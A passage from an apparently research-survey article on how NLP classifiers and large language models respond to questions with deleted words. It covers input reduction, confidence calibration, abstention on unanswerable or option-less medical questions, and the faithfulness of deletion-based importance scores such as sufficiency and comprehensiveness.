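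These questions are fluent and complete, so a model that learns to reject them has not learned to reject fragments. The reason for abstaining also differs, because the treaty question has no answer in its paragraph, while the question without "Broncos" has two answers in its own.

In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) tested how far the option to give no answer helps when the wording of a question changes. They replaced names in the question with other names of the same type and searched for a version that made the model more confident in its old answer. A BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0 was 98% sure that Fort Caroline was renamed San Mateo, and 99% sure of the same answer when the question asked what Robert Oppenheimer was renamed to. They deliberately avoided fragments because they consider it unclear how a model should behave on unnatural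 text.

With a small search, Welbl and colleagues could fool the SQuAD 2.0 model in this way on 34% of questions, compared with 70% for a model trained on the original SQuAD. The no-answer option therefore seems to help a good deal, but a larger search raised the SQuAD 2.0 figure to 54.7%. Of the 100 successful replacements they inspected, 84 were valid questions that needed a different answer or had none.

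They then added altered questions to the training data with "no answer" as the correct response. In one version they chose replacements at random, and in the other they searched for replacements that fooled the current model.

| Training on SQuAD 2.0 | Fooled, small search (%) | Fooled, large search (%) | F1, answerable | F1, unanswerable | F1, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.0 | 54.7 | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
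| Random replacements | 4.5 | 18.9 | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| Searched replacements | 11.0 | 28.3 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |

Random replacements gave the best protection, although training on random deletions had not helped Feng and colleagues' models. A model may already have low confidence on a random handful of words but still answer a fluent question about the wrong person, in which case even random replacements expose mistakes. The model with the best protection lost almost five F1 points on answerable questions and gained about as many on unanswerable ones, so the loss doesn't show in its overall F1.

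Unlike the entropy penalty, this training also helped on some unfamiliar data. Welbl and colleagues trained a model on paragraphs with only one date and tested it on paragraphs with several. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data raised its F1 from 58.2 to 65.6. When every training paragraph has only one date, a model can ignore most of the question, much as the Document Reader ignored "Broncos", but the altered questions penalize it for doing so.

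A model that can abstain may do so too often. In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) added misleading sentences to the paragraphs of answerable questions. The F1 score of a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, fell from 84.8 to 58.0, while that of a model trained on the original SQuAD fell from 91.5 to 70.5. On about a fifth of the questions, the SQuAD 2.0 model switched from a correct answer to "unanswerable". When Tran and colleagues removed the "unanswerable" option at test time, its score on the altered paragraphs rose to 75.1, higher than the other model's. Training on unanswerable questions had improved how it ranked possible answers, but it abstained too often.

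### Rules about deletions and keywords

*Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions* (Welbl, Huang and colleagues, 2020) takes another approach, requiring that a model never become more confident in its prediction, no matter which words are deleted. There are too many possible deletions to test one at a time, so the paper uses interval bound propagation. This method calculates a range that covers every value a number inside the network could take under any deletion, and carries these ranges through to the output. If the upper end of the final range doesn't exceed the original confidence, the condition holds for that example.

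They applied this to models based on decomposable attention, the design that Feng and colleagues used to test whether fragments transfer. With standard training, they could verify the condition for 2.8% of the SNLI test examples. Training with the ranges raised the share to 18.4%. Not all of the other examples violate the condition, since the calculated ranges can be wider than the true ones.

The rule would forbid the rise from 0.78 to 0.91 on the Tesla question, but it would still allow a confidence of 0.78 on "did" alone. It is also too strict for some texts. In "excellent meal though rather expensive", the last three words weaken the praise, so removing them should make a model more confident that the text is positive.

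MASKER, a keyword regulariser that Moon, Mo and colleagues published in 2021, targets a similar fault. It trains a classifier to reconstruct hidden keywords from the words around them, and to have low confidence when given the keywords without enough context. The second task resembles entropy fine-tuning, except that the fragments come from a list of keywords rather than from deleting words one by one. Training on randomly masked texts with their original labels does the opposite, since it rewards the model for keeping its prediction. Again, whether the model should be unsure depends on the task. "Sleeping" alone shouldn't settle whether a hypothesis contradicts a premise, but most people would accept "excellent" as a reason to call a review positive.

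### Accepting predictions above a threshold

This matters for systems that act on a prediction if its confidence exceeds a threshold and send the rest to a person. With a threshold of 0.8, such a system would send the complete Tesla question to a person, because the model's confidence is 0.78, but would accept the answer to the fragment "did", where confidence is 0.91. It would also send the fragment "dancing" to a person, because confidence there is 0.706. Feng and colleagues point out that users may submit incomplete input by accident, so a system can accept an answer to a fragment even when nobody was searching for one.

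Developers usually choose the confidence threshold using complete texts. Even if 95% of predictions above 0.8 are correct on those texts, we can't infer anything about fragments from that figure. Temperature scaling doesn't help either. In a model with two labels, for example, a threshold of 0.8 without scaling accepts the same inputs as a threshold of about 0.67 at a temperature of 2.

Gupta and colleagues measured how well a confidence threshold separates valid text from word salad. Among thresholds that kept accuracy on held-out valid texts within three points of the original, they chose the one that caught the most invalid texts. Before entropy training, it caught 58% of them on MNLI, 36% on sentiment and 29% on one of the paraphrase datasets. RoBERTa's average confidence on MNLI was 98% for valid texts and 94% for those with deleted words, which leaves little room for a threshold between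 them. After entropy training, a threshold caught between 89% and 99% of the invalid texts on all five datasets, and accuracy on valid texts was at most 1.4 points below the original model's.

Entropy training would also make a confidence threshold of 0.8 work better on the Tesla example, since the model's confidence on the new fragment is only 0.52. But the same threshold would reject some inputs that deserve an answer. For example, Feng and colleagues' retrained VQA model has a confidence of 0.745 on "What color is flower?", which is missing only the word "the".

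## Do large language models behave the same way?

A large language model writes free text, so it can respond to a damaged question by asking for clarification, declining to answer, or answering with a warning that it is guessing. Asked "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl?", a chatbot can reply that the two teams practised in different places and ask which one the person means. The Document Reader could only pick a stretch of the paragraph. If a large language model still answers a damaged question as before, it does so despite having alternatives that the 2018 classifiers lacked.

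When words are deleted from its input, a large language model may give the same answer with less confidence, or a different answer with equal confidence. Most deletion experiments on these models record only the answers, partly because researchers use the word "confidence" for several different quantities.

### Three kinds of confidence

The closest equivalent to a classifier's confidence is token probability. At each step, softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, but this product shrinks as answers get longer, and different wordings of the same answer split the probability between them.

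*The First Token Knows* (2026) gets around this by looking only at the first token that carries content. It takes the 100 most probable tokens at that point, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and computes

φ = 1 − H / log 100,

where H is their entropy. The score is 1 if a single token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. It isn't the probability of being right, though. A model torn equally between "Stanford" and "San" (for San Jose State) would have an entropy of 0.69 and a score of 0.85.

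Another measure of confidence is agreement between samples. The same paper samples ten answers to each question with some randomness and counts how many match the model's main answer, either word for word or in meaning. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time still gets the highest confidence score.

The last kind is stated confidence, a number the model gives when asked how sure it is. Getting this number requires no access to the model's internals, but the result depends on how the question is asked. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three formats for the request and found that the format affects the number too much for stated confidence to count as a stable property of a model. According to *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), the tone of a prompt can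 also raise the number and weaken its link to the model's internal probabilities.

A model's stated confidence is only loosely linked to the probability it gives its answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), intervening at the point in the network that produces the answer's first token had no effect on stated confidence. The model seems to assess the answer after writing it. The two measures can even move in opposite directions. In one test in *Not One Belief* (2026), the probability of Qwen2.5-7B's answer rose during a conversation on 172 of 200 trivia questions without any rise in stated confidence. On 51 of those 172, stated confidence fell. That fall did not replicate in other model families, so it may be specific to Qwen2.5-7B.

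### Programming problems with missing words

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, took 50 problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise on short problems with automatic tests. They deleted 10% of the remaining tokens from each description, ten times in a row. After each deletion, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a program, which had to pass the tests for the original problem. The deletions did not touch the starter code, which kept the function's descriptive name in one version and used the neutral placeholder "solved" in the other.

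About 85% of the programs passed with the name and about 65% without it. The models failed 8 to 15% of even the complete problems, so the deletions had almost no effect on the pass rate when the name was kept.

Ismailov and Asanova describe this as the result of removing 90% of the prompt, but that doesn't fit their deletion rule. Removing 10% of the remaining tokens ten times leaves 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and removing 90% would take 22 steps. They also report that performance without the name collapses only after at least 80% of the words are gone, but ten steps remove only about 65%. Unless they deleted words differently from how they describe it, the models kept their answers after losing about two thirds of the text.

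Memorization is a likely cause. LeetCode's problems and solutions are widely available online, so many of them were probably in the models' training data, and a descriptive name may be enough for a model to reproduce a standard solution. The 20-point drop without the name fits this explanation.

In another of their experiments, a language model changed the problem by swapping a decisive word, such as "max" for "min", so that the old solution should no longer work. With the function name visible, 46% of the programs still passed the original tests. The other 54% didn't necessarily solve the new problem, since a broken program would also fail those tests.

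Their third kind of edit, which replaced ordinary words with jargon, is harder to interpret. For example, a problem about counting runs of "non-space characters" now mentioned "phonemes". All six models in that experiment kept splitting the text at spaces. Ismailov and Asanova count this as ignoring the change, but a sensible programmer might also split the text at spaces.

Memory of the function name can't explain the 65% that passed without it. The models still had about a third of the description and the rest of the starter code, which might be enough to recognise a familiar problem or work out an unfamiliar one. Testing the models on problems published after their training would help separate these explanations. Testing programmers on the same text would also help, because a third of a long description may still make sense to a person, unlike the single word "did".

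Input reduction stops before the prediction changes, but the deletions in this experiment continued whether or not the programs passed. That is an advantage, because the pass rates don't come from a search for fragments that happen to work. However, the pass rates measure only how often answers were preserved, not how confident the models were in their code.

### Shrinking an example until it stops working

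Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, did run a search like input reduction. Their prompt asks a model to translate programming requests into logical expressions and includes a worked example of 1,749 characters. They shortened it by delta debugging, a method that programmers use to find the smallest input that triggers a bug:

1. Cut the text into two pieces and test each alone. If one of them preserves the output, discard the other and start again.
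2. If neither does, remove one piece at a time and test the rest. If the output survives, continue with the shorter text.
3. If no removal works, cut the text into twice as many pieces and repeat, until the pieces can't get any smaller.

When the process ends, removing any single remaining piece loses the output. Input reduction does not guarantee this. The output counted as preserved only if it contained the expected logical expressions for two test requests, and did so again when the test was repeated.

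The table shows how much of the example each model could do without. Temperature is the same divisor as in temperature scaling, but here it controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token.

| Model | Removed at temperature 0 (%) | Removed at temperature 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 55.1 |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 63.5 | 72.8 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 38.4 | 49.7 |
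| Qwen-2.5-32b | 70.4 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87.3 | 84.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 79.8 | 78.4 |

The average is 65.3%. Notes on how one request relates to the next were the easiest part to remove, losing 72.6% of their characters on average, while labels such as "P1" lost only 42.6%. The models seem to have relied more on the layout of the example than on its explanations.

The shortened examples often worked for other models too. At temperature zero, 22 of the 30 pairings produced usable output, with an average accuracy of 78.1%, and eight matched the full prompt perfectly. Heavily shortened examples tended to transfer worse. Qwen-2.5-32b's example of about 63 tokens was useless to every other model. At the higher temperature, it kept about 97 tokens, and the other models averaged 93.4%. Longpre and colleagues' fragments also transferred only partly between models.

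All these percentages describe a single text, so they don't show how much of a typical prompt is redundant. Alfageeh and colleagues used the same two requests both to shorten the example and to test the result. They find that larger models can do without a larger share of the text, about 4.3 percentage points more per ten billion parameters, but this trend is based on only six models. They also report that a model's "family" explains the results much better than its size. But their analysis treats each of the six models as its own family, which makes a close fit almost inevitable.

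The example also differs from a SQuAD question because it demonstrates a format, while the information needed for the answer is in the two requests, which stay whole. A meaningless fragment of the example can therefore indicate what the task is without explaining why the model gave a particular answer.

In Juston, Karim and colleagues' *Prompt Minimization* (2026), language models shortened 60 long prompts by rewriting them instead of deleting words. With the most successful method, Llama-3.1-8B cut them to 4% of their length, about five words for an average prompt, and the outputs had a similarity score of 0.89 to the originals. The score, BERTScore, compares texts by their embeddings and can be high for texts that merely share a topic, so it is a much looser standard than giving the same answer.

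### Questions without their grammar

Newer models do stop answering correctly when deletion removes the relations between words. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) filtered the questions in five datasets by part of speech and gave them to eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The mildest filter removes articles, prepositions, conjunctions and a few similar words. The next keeps only nouns, verbs and numbers, the third keeps only nouns and numbers, and the strictest keeps only the first 15 of those. Under the second filter, "How many apples are not ripe?" would become "apples are".

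Accuracy fell as the filters got stricter, to single digits in the worst cases. The missing words may not be the only reason. The maximum length of the model's reply also fell, from 400 tokens for complete questions to 20 under the strictest filter, which is hardly enough to work through an arithmetic problem.

Even with the mildest filter, GPT-5.4 wrote on average 18 more tokens per question and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 13 more. The extra text might contain doubts or attempts to reconstruct the question, but Adeyemi and colleagues measured only its length and cost, not the models' confidence.

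Deleting a small part of a prompt can be harmless if the deleted words are unimportant. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) reports that removing the least important 20% of a prompt preserved performance for most models on four tasks. The contrast between LeetCode and arithmetic problems also makes sense, since a long description of a well-known problem contains repetition, while a short arithmetic problem can depend on one word.

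### Does confidence fall when words disappear?

Obadinma and Zhu (2025) ran the experiment closest to input reduction with measured confidence, as a small part of *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*. They removed words from questions one after another and asked Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 for an answer and a confidence each time. Even with most of a question gone, average stated confidence differed from its original level by less than 15%, but the answers changed more and more often as words were removed.

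In this experiment, confidence stayed high but the answers often changed, which can't happen with input reduction. For example, a model might answer "Stanford" with 90% confidence when given the full question and "San Jose State" with 85% confidence when given a fragment.

Obadinma and Zhu also removed the most important words first, while input reduction saves them until last, so their models unsurprisingly changed answers sooner. Average confidence can hide large rises and falls that cancel out, and they describe the changes as inconsistent. But they also found that the models rarely stated low confidence about anything, which suggests that stated confidence depends little on the question.

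These models are now old. A search found no studies that removed words one at a time from the inputs of 2026 models and measured the models' confidence, so it is still unknown whether current models would stay confident on a fragment like "did".

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) contains a pair of prompts that would suit such a test. Someone has hidden a stamp in a yellow, a white or a black case, and the model must say whether it is in the yellow one and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. One prompt rules out the white and black cases, so the stamp must be in the yellow one. The other rules out only the black case, which leaves an even chance. A model that gave both answers a 5 would clearly be overconfident on the second. With SNLI fragments such as "blue" or "sleeping", people can disagree about how much confidence is justified.

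An August 2026 study of 500 medical exam questions comes closer to current conditions, though it didn't delete words one at a time. It added uncertain wording to some prompts and, in a separate test, removed the correct option from the list of answers. Accuracy fell as the uncertainty grew, but the models' confidence did not fall to match, so confident mistakes became more common. When the correct option is missing, any confidence in a remaining choice is too high because all of them are wrong. Adding uncertain wording is a weaker test of lost information because it may leave all of the question's facts in place.

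### Answering when no option is right

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested five models in a similar way. They used 500 questions from MedQA, which is based on US medical licensing exams, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on African medical schools. They removed the correct option from half the questions in each set and told the models that they could abstain if no option was appropriate. In a second, more cautious prompt, they told the models to abstain unless they were highly confident. The table shows how often each model chose an option when every option was wrong.

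| Model | MedQA, standard prompt (%) | MedQA, cautious prompt (%) | AfriMed-QA, standard prompt (%) | AfriMed-QA, cautious prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64 | 42 | 68 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81 | 65 | 82 | 66 |
| Grok 3 | 75 | 29 | 73 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 | 48 | 53 | 45 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78 | 53 | 74 | 48 |

The cautious prompt lowered the average from about 70% to 48%. On questions that still had a correct option, four of the models lost an average of only one percentage point in accuracy. Grok 3 improved the most, but it lost more accuracy on those questions.

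Some of the wrong choices may come from exam habits. If a question asks for the best next step and the best one is missing, the second best can look like an acceptable answer. Choosing an option also doesn't show that a model was sure of it. The prompt required a confidence score between 0 and 1 with every answer, but Handler and colleagues don't report these scores.

They also used 181 health questions that physicians had judged to need more context, though nothing in them suggested an emergency. These are closer to the missing "Broncos" because the question itself is incomplete. GPT-5.4 answered without asking for clarification in 73.2% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 96.1%. In one case, a patient described trembling hands without saying when or why they trembled, and Grok 3 responded with a detailed list of possible causes and interim advice. That may still be useful to the patient,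 and a direct answer isn't always a confident one. GPT-5.4 was also the main judge of all these responses, including its own.

Models may fail to ask for clarification even when they can tell that something is missing. *It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered* (2026), an article about prompting, summarises an experiment by Su and Cardie on ten models. When asked directly, the models recognised ambiguous questions 60 to 80% of the time, but in normal use they asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. The article's numbers need some caution because it wrongly states that all 500 of Handler and colleagues' MedQA questions had lost their correct option.

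### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of grading models rewards guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when uncertain, and developers who train and select models to do well on benchmarks will end up with models that guess.

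Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. On the question without "Broncos", a guess between the two teams' sites earns half a point on average under the usual grading. With a threshold of 0.75, a mistake costs three points and the same guess loses one point on average, so abstaining is better. SQuAD 2.0 already rewards abstention on its unanswerable questions.

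The argument fits Handler and colleagues' results, in which models usually chose an option even though they were free to abstain. It also offers a reason for preserved answers other than the forced choice that constrained the 2018 classifiers. Instructions can counteract the habit, but the cautious prompt removed only about a third of the wrong choices.

This kind of grading explains why a model would answer a fragment, but not why its stated confidence would be high. A benchmark that checks only the answer gives a correct guess the same point whether the stated confidence is 50% or 95%. The steady confidence that Obadinma and Zhu measured must have another source.

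## Can importance scores based on deleting words be trusted?

A heatmap of a complete question usually looks sensible because the words it highlights most strongly are ones a person would also pick out. Yet input reduction, which uses the same kind of score, can reduce the question to a fragment like "did".

Feng and colleagues use another SQuAD question to show that deleting one word can sharply change another word's importance. QuickBooks held a contest, and Death Wish Coffee beat nine other contenders to win a free commercial. The question is "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" Input reduction deletes "contest" and then "QuickBooks". When "QuickBooks" is deleted, "advertisement" drops from the most important word in the question to the least important, so it is deleted next. After a few more deletions, little more than "What won" remains.

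A heatmap's scores therefore apply only to the exact text they were computed for. Input reduction computes a new heatmap after each deletion and removes the word with the lowest score, so a word that scores high in the first heatmap can still be removed later.

### Second-order sensitivity

Feng and colleagues call this second-order sensitivity. First-order sensitivity is how much a small change to the text changes the model's output, which is what an importance score measures. Second-order sensitivity is how much the same small change alters the importance scores. For two words i and j, the importance of i before and after the deletion of j differs by

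[f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ)] − [f(x₋ⱼ) − f(x₋ᵢⱼ)],

where f is the confidence in the original label and the subscripts show which words are missing. A heatmap of the full text shows only the first bracket. The importance of j can be zero, which makes f(x) and f(x₋ⱼ) equal, and the difference can still be large.

Feng and colleagues show the QuickBooks scores only as colours, but invented numbers show how the pattern can arise. Suppose the model's confidence in "Death Wish Coffee" is 0.5 when only "advertisement" is missing, and 0.9 when both words are present, when only "QuickBooks" is missing, or when both are missing. Perhaps removing only "advertisement", which leaves "What company won free due to QuickBooks?", makes another name in the paragraph look like the answer. The importance of "advertisement" is then 0.4 while "QuickBooks" is present and zero once it is removed, and both scores are correct.

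In 2017, Ghorbani and others shifted the heatmaps of image classifiers without changing the prediction, but they searched for alterations that would do this. Feng and colleagues point out that deleting the least important word was enough to do the same with a text model. They add that a heatmap suggests a weighted sum of separate words, which is misleading for any model that combines words in a more complicated way.

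### Two words of praise

Even a model with nothing wrong with it can show second-order sensitivity, which Feng and colleagues present, alongside overconfidence, as a problem of neural networks. Suppose a sentiment classifier is given "excellent food and superb wine". Its confidence that the opinion is positive is 0.95 if only one of "excellent" and "superb" is present, and 0.50 if both are removed.

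| Words of praise left | Confidence | Importance of "excellent" | Importance of "superb" |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| "excellent" | 0.95 | 0.45 | – |
| "superb" | 0.95 | – | 0.45 |
| neither | 0.50 | – | – |

Each word of praise scores zero while both are present, so the heatmap of the full review is blank, although together they account for the whole 0.45. Deleting one raises the other's score to 0.45. People would respond much the same way, since one word of strong praise is enough to tell them that the reviewer was happy. The blank heatmap is correct in that the model doesn't need either word in particular, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model ignores them.

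Softmax causes a milder version of this even in a model that just adds up word weights. If each of two words adds 3 to the gap between the positive and negative scores, the confidence is 0.998 with both words, 0.953 with one and 0.5 with neither. A word's importance is therefore 0.045 when the other word is present and 0.453 when it has been deleted. Measured on the scores before softmax, it would be 3 in both cases. Using those scores doesn't help with the review in the table, where the second word of praise adds nothing on either scale.

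A heatmap that changes after one deletion therefore doesn't by itself mean the model is faulty. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, acknowledge the problem for leave-one-out and recompute the scores each time they remove more words. They also use beam search to look for the best order in which to remove words, which can find pairs like "excellent" and "superb" that scoring one word at a time misses.

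### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Researchers who propose a new way of finding important words need some test of whether it finds the right ones. Two tests have been standard since DeYoung and colleagues used them in their 2020 benchmark *ERASER*, and both work by removing words. Let r be the words that an explanation selects from a text x, and y the label that the model predicts:

sufficiency = f(y | x) − f(y | r)

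comprehensiveness = f(y | x) − f(y | x without r)

Sufficiency is the confidence a model loses when only the selected words remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the confidence it loses when those words are removed, so higher is better. In the restaurant review, selecting only "excellent" scores zero on both measures, which looks perfect for sufficiency but useless for comprehensiveness. Selecting both words of praise leaves sufficiency at zero and raises comprehensiveness to 0.45. An explanation can therefore score well on sufficiency by including any part of the evidence that works alone, but comprehensiveness rewards including all of it.

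For the Tesla question, the sufficiency of "did" is 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13. An explanation that highlighted the entire question would score zero, because nothing would be missing. By this measure, "did" explains the answer better than the whole question does.

BERT was more confident on the fragment than on the full question for 85% of Longpre and colleagues' SQuAD questions, so all those fragments have negative sufficiency. Comprehensiveness might flag some of them, since removing "did" from the Tesla question probably changes little, but nobody has published that figure.

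Both tests remain in wide use. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) repeats the rule that lower sufficiency means a more faithful explanation, one that better reflects how the model reached its prediction. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) uses both to judge a new way of scoring words. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, optimise for both directly. Their method gives each word a mask value between 0 and 1 and adjusts the values until the model gives the predicted class a high score on the unmasked part and a low score on the rest. A further term favours connected passages over isolated words, because a reader needs the context to tell whether a word like "good" is negated. That term should discourage explanations like "did", which sufficiency alone would reward.

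A method can get a better sufficiency score either by finding the words that the model relied on in the full text or by finding a fragment on which the model happens to be overconfident. Ranking methods by average sufficiency doesn't distinguish between these cases. Reporting how often the score is negative would at least show how common such fragments are.

*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) runs a more direct check on models that should have learned no connection between the class and any word or position. No word should be highlighted for these models, so if the tests work, a method that consistently highlights certain words or positions should score badly.

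Sun (2026) concludes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that sufficiency and comprehensiveness each test only one kind of dependence between the words and the prediction, and recommends using them alongside other measures. In one of Sun's studies, even highlighted words that scored well for faithfulness were not necessarily good indicators of how a language model had used the documents it was given.

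Published versions of the tests also differ, so their scores are hard to compare. *Hybrid Attribution Priors* divides comprehensiveness by the original confidence. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) measures confidence in the true label instead of the predicted one, which matters whenever the model is wrong. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts the tests to generated text and reverses the usual convention, so high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are good. Comprehensiveness is also limited for large language models, because a model can often write much the same text from memory after the selected sentences are deleted.

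### Lost information or unfamiliar text?

Leave-one-out, sufficiency and comprehensiveness all depend on the model's response to texts with missing words, and most models never saw such texts in training. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues objected that this makes a drop in performance after a deletion ambiguous, because the model may have lost information it needed or the input may have been too unfamiliar. They proposed removing the supposedly important features from the training data as well and retraining the model, so that inputs with gaps are no longer unfamiliar.

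Madsen and colleagues object that retraining takes a lot of computation, can reveal the correct label through the pattern of gaps, and tests a different model from the one that needed explaining. Retraining can also give misleading results when words are redundant. If training reviews contain both "excellent" and "superb" and every "excellent" is deleted, the retrained model learns to use "superb" and does just as well. "Excellent" then looks unimportant even if the original model relied on it.

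Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the drop in confidence is not ambiguous for a single trained model, because replacing certain words caused it. Training on damaged texts might have led to a different response, but only by producing a different model.

Importance scores based on deleting words correctly identify what caused the drop in the model's confidence, but removing or replacing a word can have two effects at once. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call them deletion and spoofing. Deletion takes away information, while spoofing adds false information that makes the model treat the input as a different one, or as unlike anything in its training data. Removing "not" from "not good" does both, since it leaves praise. Someone who asks how much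 a word matters normally wants to know only the effect of deletion.

Li and Janson studied parts of a network instead of words. To switch a part off with as little spoofing as possible, they replace its output with whichever constant value does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median part, the damage was 11.1% of what replacing the output with zeros caused, so most of its apparent importance when replaced with zeros was spoofing. The share could be quite different for words in a text, but even within a single model, it can be unclear how much of an importance score is spoofing.

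Hase and colleagues give another reason to avoid unfamiliar inputs. They assume that readers expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. But a model's response to an input unlike any training example depends heavily on other things, such as its random starting weights. Readers then get a different kind of information than they expected, and Hase and colleagues call such an explanation socially misaligned.

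They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. To explain a prediction, someone replaces the word with the mask symbol and subtracts the new confidence from the old. The mask symbol wasn't in the dictionary, so the model never learned what sentiment to give it. If the confidence for "excellent" is 0.95 and the mask symbol happens to get 0.90, the word's importance is 0.05. In another training run, the mask symbol might get 0.30, making the importance 0.65, even though the two models agree on every real word.

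Chance affects which fragment a question is reduced to. Longpre and colleagues' BERT models, which differed only in their random seed, reduced just a third of SQuAD questions to the same fragment. Whether that undermines an explanation depends on the explanation's purpose. Hase and colleagues base their argument on what a typical reader expects, but their experiments don't test this with readers. An engineer whose system receives incomplete questions wants to know how the model responds to "did", regardless of whether it learned that response or got it by chance.

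### What to put in the gap

Some ways of replacing deleted words may disturb a model less than others. Hase and colleagues compared five methods on SNLI and on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, using ten training runs each of BERT and RoBERTa. They removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words with each method and measured how far accuracy fell.

| Replacement rule | What the model receives | Result |
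|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | the other words can no longer draw on the removed word | among the best two |
| Mask symbol | BERT's or RoBERTa's mask symbol in place of the word | among the best two |
| Deletion | the remaining words close up | up to 4.72 points below the attention mask (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero vector | an embedding made up of zeros | up to 10.45 points below the mask symbol (BERT, SST-2) |
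| Plausible words | an average over likely substitutes | often more than 10 points below the best |

Input reduction deletes words, so its results may partly depend on that choice. Hase and colleagues take higher accuracy as a sign that a text is more familiar to the model. The last row makes this doubtful, because a text full of plausible words surely looks the most ordinary of the five, yet it did worst. The substitutes probably added misleading information. The test seems to measure how much a rule interferes with the remaining words, which is useful to know but differs from familiarity.

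Filling gaps with plausible words was the proposal of Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*. They ask how the prediction would change if some other word stood in the same place. BERT estimates how likely each substitute w is, given the rest of the text, and they average the classifier's predictions accordingly:

f(y | x₋ᵢ) = Σ f(y | x₋ᵢ with w in the gap) · P(w | x₋ᵢ)

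BERT has more than 30,000 tokens to choose from, so they skip any with a probability below 0.00001.

In an example from Kim and colleagues, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding symbol lowers this to 0.890. They measure importance as the drop in log odds, the base-two logarithm of p/(1 − p). The comma scores about 2.5, which means the odds fall to about a sixth of their original value. The effect nearly vanishes when plausible substitutes replace the comma instead. The word "a" gives 0.977. The word "not" gives 0.457, but BERT assigns it a probability of only 0.002, so it lowers the weighted average by about 0.001.

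The method helps with such uninformative words. Across 500 explanations, words that people had tagged as neutral in sentiment scored 0.053 on average, compared with 0.175 when zeros replaced them. The ten highest-scoring tokens in each sentence included 72% of the words tagged as positive, up from 64%.

Kim and colleagues also ran a deletion test, replacing the most important words first and recording how quickly confidence fell. Lower scores are better, and their method scored 0.497, compared with 0.517 for an "unknown word" symbol and 0.528 for the zero rule. The advantage is small, and the test is not independent of the method, because the same BERT model chose the replacement words in both. They also stopped after replacing 20% of the tokens, since BERT's suggestions get worse as more words are missing. We therefore can't learn much from the method about fragments of one or two words,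 where almost all of the text is missing.

Plausible substitutes also change what the score means, because it now measures what a word adds to what its neighbours already suggest. In "the food was excellent and we will certainly be back", BERT is likely to fill the gap with "good" or "great", so "excellent" gets a low score. In "excellent food and superb wine", both words would score near zero, as with leave-one-out.

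Kim and colleagues assume that unfamiliar texts lower a model's confidence and so make trivial words look important, as happened with the comma. But in the Tesla question, unfamiliar fragments raised the model's confidence, which makes the missing words look unimportant. So when deleting words leaves out-of-distribution text, the importance score may be wrong, but we can't tell from that alone whether it is too high or too low.

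Later proposals haven't settled what a neutral replacement is. Brinner and Zarrieß use the padding symbol because models learn to ignore it in training, yet Kim and colleagues' comma example uses padding to show how misleading a fixed replacement can be. Padding may mislead because it normally comes after a text, not in the middle of it. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* also reports "soft" versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which set a random part of each word's embedding to zero, depending on the word's importance. A partly erased embedding doesn't belong to any word, so it's unclear whether it resembles the model's training data any more than a missing word does.

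### Training on texts with gaps

If the problem is that texts with missing words are unfamiliar to the model, one remedy is to train it on such texts from the start. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every training text, keep a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the copy's words, and leave the label unchanged. This lowers accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but it raises accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminates the differences between replacement rules.

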